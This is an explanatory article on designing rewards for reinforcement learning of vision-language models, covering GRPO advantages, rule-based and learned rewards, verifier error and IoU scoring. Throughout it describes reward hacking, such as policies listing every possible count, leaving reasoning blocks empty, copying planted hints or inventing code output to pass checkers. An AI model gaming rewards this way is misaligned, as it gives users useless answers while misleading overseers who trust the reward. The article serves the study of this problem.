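# Reward design for reinforcement learning of vision-language models: rule-based and learned rewards

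## What does the reward do when a vision-language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and produces text. Such models answer questions about photographs, read charts and documents, solve geometry problems from diagrams, and locate objects. In reinforcement learning, one of the last stages of training, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Reward design is the choice of that scoring procedure. The model learns to produce the kinds of answers that score highly, including any that the procedure scores highly by mistake.

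It is harder to establish how much of the result depends on the reward. In their survey of work on language models, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call reward modelling "a central architect of reasoning alignment". They also warn that the algorithm, data and sampling procedure confound any attempt to isolate the reward's contribution.

### Copying answers and scoring answers

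Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors, with a language model, which takes in those vectors along with the words of the prompt and writes the response. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, a single linear layer maps the encoder's vectors into the space where the language model represents words, as Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*.

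The response comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the tokens so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these. In the notation of *MIRL* (2026), a training method for VLMs, with I for the image, q for the question and y for the response:

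π(y | I, q) = π(y₁ | I, q) × π(y₂ | I, q, y₁) × …

In reinforcement learning terms, the VLM is a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible actions. Box coordinates and mouse clicks also count as actions, because the model writes them as text. *HopChain* (2026) presents the reinforcement learning problem for VLMs as nearly identical to the text-only one, with the image in the input as the main difference.

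Supervised fine-tuning trains a policy to copy example responses. Developers collect prompts with finished responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. The policy therefore learns errors in the examples as readily as correct content. LLaVA's developers obtained 150,000 training examples from a text-only version of GPT-4, which was given captions and bounding-box labels instead of the pictures, and Sun and colleagues note that some of the resulting text did not match the images.

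Reinforcement learning needs a way to score responses, but no example response to copy. The policy samples several responses, called rollouts, to a prompt. Training then makes the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable, so it can only strengthen what the policy already produces occasionally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its language model of that name, states, for example, that pretraining on a large amount of mathematics and code had enabled the base model to generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

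### One step of GRPO

Much of the recent work on VLMs uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced the algorithm. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops this network and instead compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

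Suppose the prompt is a photograph of a street with the question "How many bicycles are there?", and the stored answer is 3. The policy produces a group of four rollouts, each with some reasoning and a final number. Two end in 3, one in 2 and one in 4. A matching program gives the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage A:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

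The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update makes the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely and those in the two wrong ones less likely. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a lucky guess after misreading the picture is reinforced as much as a careful count. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to fix this weakness.

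Rewards can also take values between 0 and 1. If the task is to draw a box around an object, the reward can be the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Four rollouts with IoU 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.27, which gives advantages of about +1.46, +0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. The box with IoU 0.3 overlaps its object, but training still makes it less likely because its IoU is below the group's mean. If the other three boxes each had an IoU of only 0.1, the same box would have an advantage of about +1.73.

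Clipping limits the update by removing any further gain from changing a response's probability once it has moved outside a set range relative to its probability under the policy that sampled it. An optional penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also limits the update. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with this difference, and a coefficient sets its strength.

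Use of the KL penalty varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 and 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and 16 rollouts, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the policy closer to its recent versions than to its starting point. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for VLMs that reason about images and video, uses a close relative of GRPO with no KL term. However, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments with models trained from scratch, GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, with errors rising during training.

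### Silent groups and small terms

If all four rollouts count the bicycles correctly, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all four answers are wrong, because GRPO's signal comes from differences between rewards within the group.

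Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact form of the update for right-or-wrong rewards. With k correct responses out of G, the update is the contrast between the correct and incorrect responses multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is largest when half the responses are correct. A group produces no update when its responses are all correct or all incorrect, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G if the policy solves the question with probability p. For groups of eight, that probability is under 1% when p is 50% and 66% when p is 5%. On Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 text-only mathematics problems with measured success rates, they put the share of groups that produce no update at 44%.

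Image tasks may well have more lopsided groups than this, since a VLM can fail by misperceiving the image as well as by reasoning badly. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues this, and also that dividing by a small standard deviation gives nearly unanimous groups too much influence. One correct rollout among eight receives an advantage of +2.65. But by Bay and Yearick's formula, the whole group still moves the policy less than an evenly split one: its factor is 0.33, compared with 0.5. Without the division, the factors would be 0.11 and 0.25, so the division narrows the relative gap but doesn't close it.

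Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 100, 100, 0, 0 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0, 0 or 0.501, 0.501, 0.500, 0.500. This is harmless when the small differences are meaningful, but when they are noise, GRPO amplifies it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with a dense, noisy learned reward and made little difference with a sparse, noise-free one.

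The same arithmetic can cancel the small weight that many recipes give to a format reward, which they add so that a program can find the final answer in the response. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) uses 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for format, with the stated aim of putting correctness first while keeping a small incentive for parseable responses. Suppose all four rollouts on a hard question are wrong and two have the right format. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are the same advantages that separated right from wrong answers in the bicycle example. Here they depend only on format, and the small weight of 0.1 does not reduce them. Correctness has the larger effect again as soon as one rollout is right. For example, rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give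 advantages of about +1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74.

Format rewards probably do limited damage, because models learn the format quickly. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes format rewards that saturate early in training. Once every rollout has the right format, they all get the same format reward. Designers can also prevent the problem entirely. *SFT or RL?* (2025) makes correct format a precondition for all other rewards, so four wrong answers all score zero. Nguyen and colleagues keep the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but drop every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. A filter that dropped only groups with identical total rewards would keep groups whose rewards differ only because of format. A length or style reward can likewise determine which rollouts are reinforced when the main reward is tied, and it does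 not necessarily saturate.

### Rules and learned scores

GRPO accepts any number as a reward, and designers obtain that number in two main ways.

A rule-based reward comes from a hand-written program. A typical one measures how much the predicted box overlaps the correct box, using only their coordinates. If the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right, the two share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the program returns an IoU of one third. *PointRL* (2026) lists answer accuracy, box overlap and mask overlap (the same idea applied to an object's exact outline) as the usual rules for visual tasks.

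A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts a judgement. Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers an image with two responses and asked which contained fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support. If the responses tied, the workers chose the more helpful one. Ten thousand such comparisons cost about $3,000. The researchers then trained a copy of the VLM, altered to output a single number, to score the preferred response above the other. The trained model could score new responses without a person. A program that checks whether a response matches a reference answer could not do this, because an open question about a photograph has many good answers.

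In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that keeps RLHF's objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. "Verifiable" refers only to the result, which a program can check, and not to how the model reached it. Neither term specifies the algorithm. *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* first used GRPO with a learned reward model.

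For VLMs, rewards learned from human preferences came before rule-based ones. Sun and colleagues presented LLaVA-RLHF in September 2023 as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF. It reached 94% of text-only GPT-4's score on a benchmark of image conversations, where the best earlier methods had reached 87%. The field turned to rule-based rewards after *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025. Its experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from answer checking and a format rule, without supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes considerable computing power. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher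 said R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models.

The recipe moved to images within months, partly because visual datasets already contained boxes, counts and labels that a program could check answers against. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of these early projects, lists others that trained VLMs to count objects and solve illustrated mathematics problems. Learned rewards remained in use. *DeepSeek-R1* used them for helpfulness and safety, though only in the last 400 steps of its final stage. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLM trained with checkable rewards where a correct answer exists and learned preference models where none does.

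### Reward hacking

The intended objective is what designers want from a response, and the reward only approximates it. Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective, or that damage it. Suppose the designers want the model to reason about the picture before answering, so they add 0.1 to the reward when a program finds a reasoning block that contains text. A policy that fills the block with "Let me look at the image" and then guesses gains 0.1 on every question without improving its reasoning.

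DeepSeek recorded a more serious case while training with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. Sun and colleagues give a reason for using a KL penalty, which is that it can slow this kind of drift. However, the penalty also slows wanted changes.

The reward errors that can lead to hacking are those that depend on a feature the policy can vary from one rollout to the next, such as length, layout or a confident tone. If a grader adds 0.01 only to long responses, that bonus can determine the entire GRPO update in a group whose responses otherwise score the same. Adding 0.2 to every response, however, changes no advantage, because the group mean rises by the same amount.

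## Why is a good reward so hard to specify?

Every rollout needs a reward, so a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts per step needs 512,000 scores. Sun and colleagues paid their crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison, and at that price having people judge every rollout would cost about $150,000. Designers therefore score something that a program or a model can check quickly, such as whether the final number in a response matches a stored one. The check may agree with the intended objective on every response the designers had in mind, but training samples many others and reinforces the ones that pass, whether or not they meet the objective.

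Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a reward as a lossy compression of what people want. Many different responses get the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score equally, and training then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. The survey offers this as a hypothesis, and it does not predict how much damage a particular error in the reward will do. That depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

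### Random and systematic errors

A verifier is any program or model that decides whether a response is correct. It makes a false positive when it passes a wrong answer and a false negative when it fails a right one. Suppose it passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of right ones, regardless of what they contain. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the expected gap between them is:

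(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. Right answers still get a higher reward on average, so learning is slower but continues in the right direction. In a large GRPO group where half the answers are right, the average advantages are about +0.70 for right answers and −0.70 for wrong ones, instead of +1 and −1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this gap Youden's index and analyses its effect on training. According to the summary in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the analysis predicts that training collapses if the gap is negative and can reach perfect accuracy if it is positive.

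Errors that follow a pattern are different because a policy can learn to exploit them. Suppose the program that checks bicycle counts searches the whole response for the stored number, and every photograph shows between one and six bicycles. The response "1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6" then always passes. A policy that counts correctly 40% of the time averages a reward of 0.4 per question by counting and 1 by listing, so it gains 0.6 by switching to a response that is useless to the user.

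This is hard to predict from the verifier's initial error rate. If one wrong answer in 200 is a list, the false-positive rate is only 0.5%. But on a hard photograph, the list may be the only one of eight rollouts that passes, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. As lists become more common, *a* rises towards 1 and the gap shrinks towards zero.

Egashira and colleagues compared how the two kinds of error affected language models learning to add and subtract decimals. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A verifier that rejected correct answers containing a certain formatting mark had much the same effect, because the models stopped using the mark.

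Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier also passed answers close to the true one, nearly every rollout was passing by about step 50. That left GRPO almost nothing to learn from, so accuracy levelled off below that of clean training. Accuracy also levelled off when the verifier passed any response containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models had begun to write Python-like code and make up its output. One response gave about −33.05 for a sum that comes to 79.637.

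The initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes occurred. A verifier that accepted near misses asymmetrically around the true answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them symmetrically caused only a plateau, even though it made strictly more errors.

### When a proxy can mislead

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true reward, meaning the one that captures the intended objective exactly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely optimise a proxy. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with:

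J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 versus 0) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room.

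However, a VLM's policy is a set of probabilities. Suppose the robot can also clean only the attic, on half of all days. That earns 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy has become hackable.

The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, in environments with finitely many states and actions. Roughly, such a set includes some policy together with every policy reachable by small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions that both distinguish between policies can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so unless the two rankings coincide, some small change to the policy raises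 one average and lowers the other.

The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies. A useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward is guaranteed to exist unless the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified this exception, a small correction to the original theorem. The theorem does not establish whether the proxy can be computed efficiently.

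Neither result settles what happens to a VLM. A neural network has far too few parameters to set the probability of every token in every context independently, so the policies it can represent do not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets of this kind allow a nontrivial unhackable proxy and others do not. They add that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes both rewards rose for a while before the true one suddenly fell. They advise testing a trained policy before deploying it, however good the proxy looks.

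Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, draw a stronger conclusion, that hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a bug that designers can correct. They adapt an economic model of workers whose pay depends on only some of their duties. In their version a response has N qualities, the evaluation covers K of them with K smaller than N, and the model has limited effort to divide among them, with diminishing returns. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour. If the designer gives a quality the weight w and the evaluation gives it r, the model acts as if the weight were:

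- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it does not cover

Wang and Huang prove that the model never puts more effort into the qualities the reward doesn't cover than the designer's ideal, and typically puts in less. For example, suppose the designer cares equally about a correct count and a truthful description of the scene, but the reward covers only the count. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for the count and 0.5 for the description. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal division is 50% each, but the model puts 80% into the count and 20% into the description. The total value to the designer is then about 5% below the ideal.

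This is a weaker kind of hacking than the collapse in the "python" experiment. The model is compared with an ideal division of the same effort, so it could improve on every quality and still count as hacking. Much of the conclusion also follows directly from the assumption that uncovered qualities lose weight. Wang and Huang accept that the result fails if the evaluation covers every quality, and that the distortion shrinks when the same effort improves several qualities. For instance, looking carefully at the photograph should improve both the count and the description.

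### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Both of these theories leave out how training gets from one policy to another. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse the path itself, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite list of responses and exact gradients in place of sampled ones. When the responses share no features, the rate at which training pushes a response up is its probability multiplied by its advantage. (The advantage here is the reward minus the policy's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

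As a result, common mediocre responses can crowd out rare good ones. In their simulations, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. Suppose the policy initially gives the best response a probability of 1%, the mediocre one 30% and the rest 69%. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages are 1.44 for the best response and 1.24 for the mediocre one. Multiplying each advantage by its response's probability gives 0.014 and 0.372, so the mediocre response is reinforced about 26 times as strongly. The policy concentrates on it, the gradient almost vanishes, and learning can stall for an arbitrarily long time.

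A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this trap, so that error helps. Other errors do almost nothing:

- A wrong score below the policy's initial average usually has little effect, unless it falls on the best response, because training does not favour responses that score below average.
- A wrong score on a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect over a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer the response has to be for this guarantee to hold.

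A reward is harmful when it gives high scores to bad responses, or when it gives middling scores to bad responses that the policy produces more often than the best one.

Partial credit can cause the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some further runs with constraints of unequal difficulty, only partial credit succeeded.

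An IoU reward also gives partial credit, since a rough box earns something. In the theory, though, a mediocre response need not block learning when it resembles the best one, and a rough box differs from a tight one only in its coordinates. Partial credit is therefore probably less likely to block learning with an IoU reward than with a reward for two unrelated constraints.

These categories are not yet a reliable way to choose a reward. Shang and colleagues used them to predict which of 13 learned reward models would train the best policy. Discounting the errors that the theory treats as harmless usually improved the prediction, but the correlation with actual results stayed below 0.4.

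### Two experiments with known errors

In most training runs, nobody knows which of the answers that pass the verifier are wrong. For *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a text task where these wrong answers could be identified. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with two digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose beginning was wrong, so a model could hack the reward by copying the hint.

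The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses in each. On test prompts, the share of responses that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

The run would have looked successful to anyone watching only the reward. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record could have corrected this impression. Two versions of a task can share a verifier even if every passing response is correct in one version and some are wrong in the other. The policy gets the same rewards in both, so the records have the same distribution and no monitor that uses only the records can tell the versions apart. A person who knows the task can tell them apart by reading the responses, but only by using information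 about correctness that the verifier did not supply.

Audits supply such information deliberately, by revealing whether some of the passing responses are truly correct. The researchers used these labels to estimate which change to the model's parameters would make hacks more likely. They removed the part of that change that would affect the pass rate, then moved the parameters in the opposite direction to what remained. Final correctness was 97.2% when every passing response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were, which took about 72 labels per run. A simpler version without the removal step improved more slowly but did at least as well by the end (98.4% and 96.1%), so the labels evidently mattered more than that step.

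In this experiment, GRPO amplified an existing hack rather than discovering one. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy hints, and 39.1% of its responses were hacks before reinforcement learning began. In the paper's simpler simulations, the results depended heavily on the initial share of hacks among passing responses. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10%, it rose for as long as the simulation ran.

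Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied another property of a hack, the number of prompts it works on. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer, so its false-positive rate stayed constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

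Before reinforcement learning, the hack fraction (the chance that a passing answer is wrong, averaged over problems) was 0.128. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced the hack fraction to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 on average and accuracy at 84.0%. The hack fraction varied widely across the ten runs with a shared wrong answer, from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO in groups of eight, where the hack fraction fell by 0.103 with separate wrong answers and rose by 0.663 with a shared one.

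This happens because all the problems train the same parameters. If only one problem accepts "47", the other 63 penalise that answer whenever the model gives it, and the penalty carries over to the one that accepts it. If all of them accept it, they all reinforce it. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

This matters for repairing a verifier. Li and colleagues started from a model with both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered ones led to 90.9%. Tripling the learning rate (the size of each update) widened the gap from 8 points to 38. As in the hint-copying task, the researchers had planted the hacks in advance, and a network this small may behave differently from a VLM.

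### What images add

None of these experiments used images, which add further sources of error. The evidence for an answer is in the image, but the usual checker reads only text. If a response mentions three bicycles, one of them behind a van, and the stored answer is 3, the checker passes it whether or not there is a van. Similarly, a text-only judge model with a reference caption can't check any detail that the caption leaves out.

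A photograph can also have many acceptable descriptions. "A cyclist waits at a red light" and "Three bicycles stand outside a bakery" may both be true of the same street scene but share almost no words. A checker that requires a close match with one stored caption will reject good descriptions. Accepting a looser match will reject fewer of them but let through more false ones.

Labels can omit objects as well. Suppose a photograph shows three bicycles, one half hidden, and the annotator counted two. The right answer, 3, always fails, and 2 always passes. This is worse than the false negatives in the decimal experiment, where the models could rephrase a right answer until it passed. With the bicycles, b is 1, so the gap 1 − a − b equals −a, and training moves the policy towards the annotator's mistake. In detection, the same omission penalises a correct box around the unlabelled bicycle.

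If the results of Li and colleagues carry over to images, one careless label should do little harm, because the labels on other photographs outweigh it. If annotators habitually skipped half-hidden objects, the harm would be greater, because the same error would affect thousands of photographs.

Finally, the policy can guess. A blind guess among four options passes a quarter of the time, and a guess based on what such pictures usually show may pass far more often. Wang and colleagues list this bypassing of perception as one way multimodal models exploit checks on the final answer.

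### When an imperfect reward is good enough

Training can tolerate a lot of verifier error under the right conditions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. With probability p, they reversed every test result in a group of rollouts. This flips the sign of the group's advantages, so an advantage of A becomes (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A on average, which has the right sign as long as p is below 0.5. This is the earlier formula with a and b both equal to p.

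The model's score on held-out problems was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct results. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within 1 point of that, and with 30% it was 2 points lower. It dropped substantially at 40% and above. These are averages over a few runs on 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% runs from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. The researchers left out mathematics, where earlier work had found that Qwen models can learn even from incorrect rewards.

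The noise in this experiment was unusually harmless because the researchers drew it anew each time a problem came up, regardless of the response. Plesner and colleagues say it does not represent a verifier that consistently makes the same kinds of mistakes. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. With one run per judge, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, but it shows that a weak judge can lower the score far more than 20% random noise does.

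An imperfect reward is therefore most likely to be good enough when right answers pass more often than wrong ones on nearly every kind of prompt, and when the policy's responses cannot influence the reward's errors. Any loophole should be one that the policy rarely exploits or that works on few prompts. Designers can estimate all of this on a labelled sample before training, but the estimate covers only the policy's responses at that point, and training can change them quickly.

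## How are rule-based rewards built for images, and how do models exploit them?

A rule-based reward makes systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit, but the designer can read its code and fix the faulty line. Most rules for images compare the response with a stored answer, and their loopholes depend on how they measure the match.

### Text, numbers and format

The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 if the answer is identical to the stored one and 0 otherwise. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this rule to train a 2-billion-parameter VLM to name flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. With one example per class, about 100 images in all, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by 24.3%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 4.3%.

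Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Liu and colleagues show a sample response that identifies a dog as "Japanese Chin (or Japanese Spaniel)", two names for the same breed. An exact match against "Japanese Chin" would score it 0. A looser program could check whether the answer contains the label, but then a list of twenty breeds that included the right one would also pass, just as the list of every possible bicycle count did.

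Many programs therefore normalise both answers before comparing them. Twinkle's *OlympiadBench Reward*, written for competition problems in mathematics and physics, standardises fractions, units and notation, then accepts either matching text or a number within a tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the question. A 5% tolerance rightly accepts 1,950 as a reading of a chart bar that stands for 2,000 sales, but it would also accept the year 1950 when the answer is 2000.

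Transcribing the text in an image calls for a graded rule, because long transcriptions are rarely perfect. The usual choice is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another:

R = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

Suppose a receipt reads "TOTAL 48.50" and the policy writes "TOTAL 43.50". Only one character in 11 is wrong, so the reward is 0.91 even though the amount is wrong. If the policy instead writes "48.50 TOTAL", it has read every character correctly but changed the order, so the edit distance is 10 and the reward is 0.09. A designer who cares mainly about the amount would do better to extract it and match it separately.

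A format check tests only the layout of the response. *GuirlVG* (2025), a study of training models to locate items on screens, gives an example that returns 1 when a reasoning block comes before an answer block. The pattern would also match an empty reasoning block, and trained models sometimes write almost nothing there. In *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), a blog post on the experiments behind VLM-R1, one trained model's entire reasoning was "4" before it drew boxes around four plastic chairs, and "image." before it drew a box around an iron door. Some rewards in those experiments also favoured short responses. Such brief reasoning is efficient if the designers want only boxes, but the format check does not ensure an explanation if they want one.

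In the same post, the format reward of a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 15 steps. *Complete Multimodal GRPO Experiment Workflow*, a tutorial for the SWIFT training framework, recommends starting from an instruction-tuned model mainly because it earns the format reward sooner.

### One box or one click

A program stores a box as the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). Suppose the correct box around a bicycle is (100, 100, 300, 200) and the policy predicts (150, 120, 330, 220). The overlap runs from the larger of the two left edges to the smaller of the two right edges, and likewise from top to bottom:

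- Overlap: (300 − 150) × (200 − 120) = 12,000
- Areas of the two boxes: 20,000 and 18,000
- Area they cover together: 20,000 + 18,000 − 12,000 = 26,000
- IoU: 12,000 / 26,000 ≈ 0.46

A graded IoU reward gives this box 0.46. The accuracy rule in *GuirlVG* gives a reward of 1 only when the IoU exceeds 0.5, so this box gets 0.

For an agent that operates a graphical user interface (GUI), the position of the click usually matters more than the outline of the target. The standard rule, as *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) writes it for a click at (x, y), is:

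R = 1 if x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂, otherwise 0

When the policy outputs only a box, the program tests the centre of the box instead. The centre of the predicted bicycle box is (240, 170), which lies inside the correct box, so this rule gives the same prediction a reward of 1.

An all-or-nothing rule gives a near miss the same reward as a wild one. In the earlier GRPO example, a threshold of 0.5 turns the four boxes' IoUs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 into rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Later in training, all four boxes may exceed 0.5, and the group then produces no update. Raising the threshold can make the rewards differ again. At 0.75, only the first of the original boxes would pass, with an advantage of +1.73. But a threshold this high at the start of training would fail nearly every box on a hard image, which is why it is raised in stages. Shen and colleagues mention one method of this kind,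 Curr-ReFT, which trains in three stages with progressively harder rewards.

A graded score needs no such schedule, but it rewards precision that the labels may not have. If an annotator's box around a 20-pixel icon is shifted 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, a perfect prediction has an IoU of only 0.68. The same error on a 200-pixel object gives an IoU of 0.96. GRPO rescales the reward differences within a group even when they are small, so a policy that already finds the icon every time can end up learning the annotator's errors.

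Designers often combine several reward terms, and a gate grants one term only if the response has already met another. The detection score in *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* sets a box's IoU to 0 if its label is wrong, which avoids rewarding the policy for well-drawn boxes around the wrong things. However, the gated term has no effect until some rollout passes the gate. *GUI-C$^2$* (2026), a method that refines its clicks in stages, applies a related idea by scoring each later click against the best one from the earlier stages.

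### Scoring a list of boxes

In detection tasks, the model must find every object of the named kinds, so the program has to pair predicted boxes with true ones before it can score them. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* pairs them greedily, repeatedly taking the remaining pair with the highest IoU. UlrickBL, in *Training Qwen3 VL to label bbox*, uses Hungarian matching, which finds the best overall pairing. With either method, the order in which the model lists its boxes does not affect the score.

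Liu and colleagues then average the IoU over the n boxes that the model predicted, counting an unmatched box as 0:

R = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoUₙ) / n

Extra boxes lower this average, but missing ones do not. Suppose a photograph shows three bicycles. If the policy boxes them with IoU 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the reward is 0.7. If it boxes only the first, the reward rises to 0.9, so the formula as written favours leaving out difficult objects.

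A second term scores the confidence c that the model states for each box. The reward is c if the box matches and 1 − c if it doesn't. If a box has probability p of matching, the expected reward is pc + (1 − p)(1 − c). This is linear in c, so c = 1 gives the highest expected reward whenever p exceeds 0.5. For a box with a 60% chance of matching, the model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence.

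These weaknesses evidently did not ruin the training. Average precision, a measure that does count missed objects, rose from 9.6 to 27.9 on COCO categories that the model had not trained on. (COCO is a standard set of photographs with boxes for 80 categories.)

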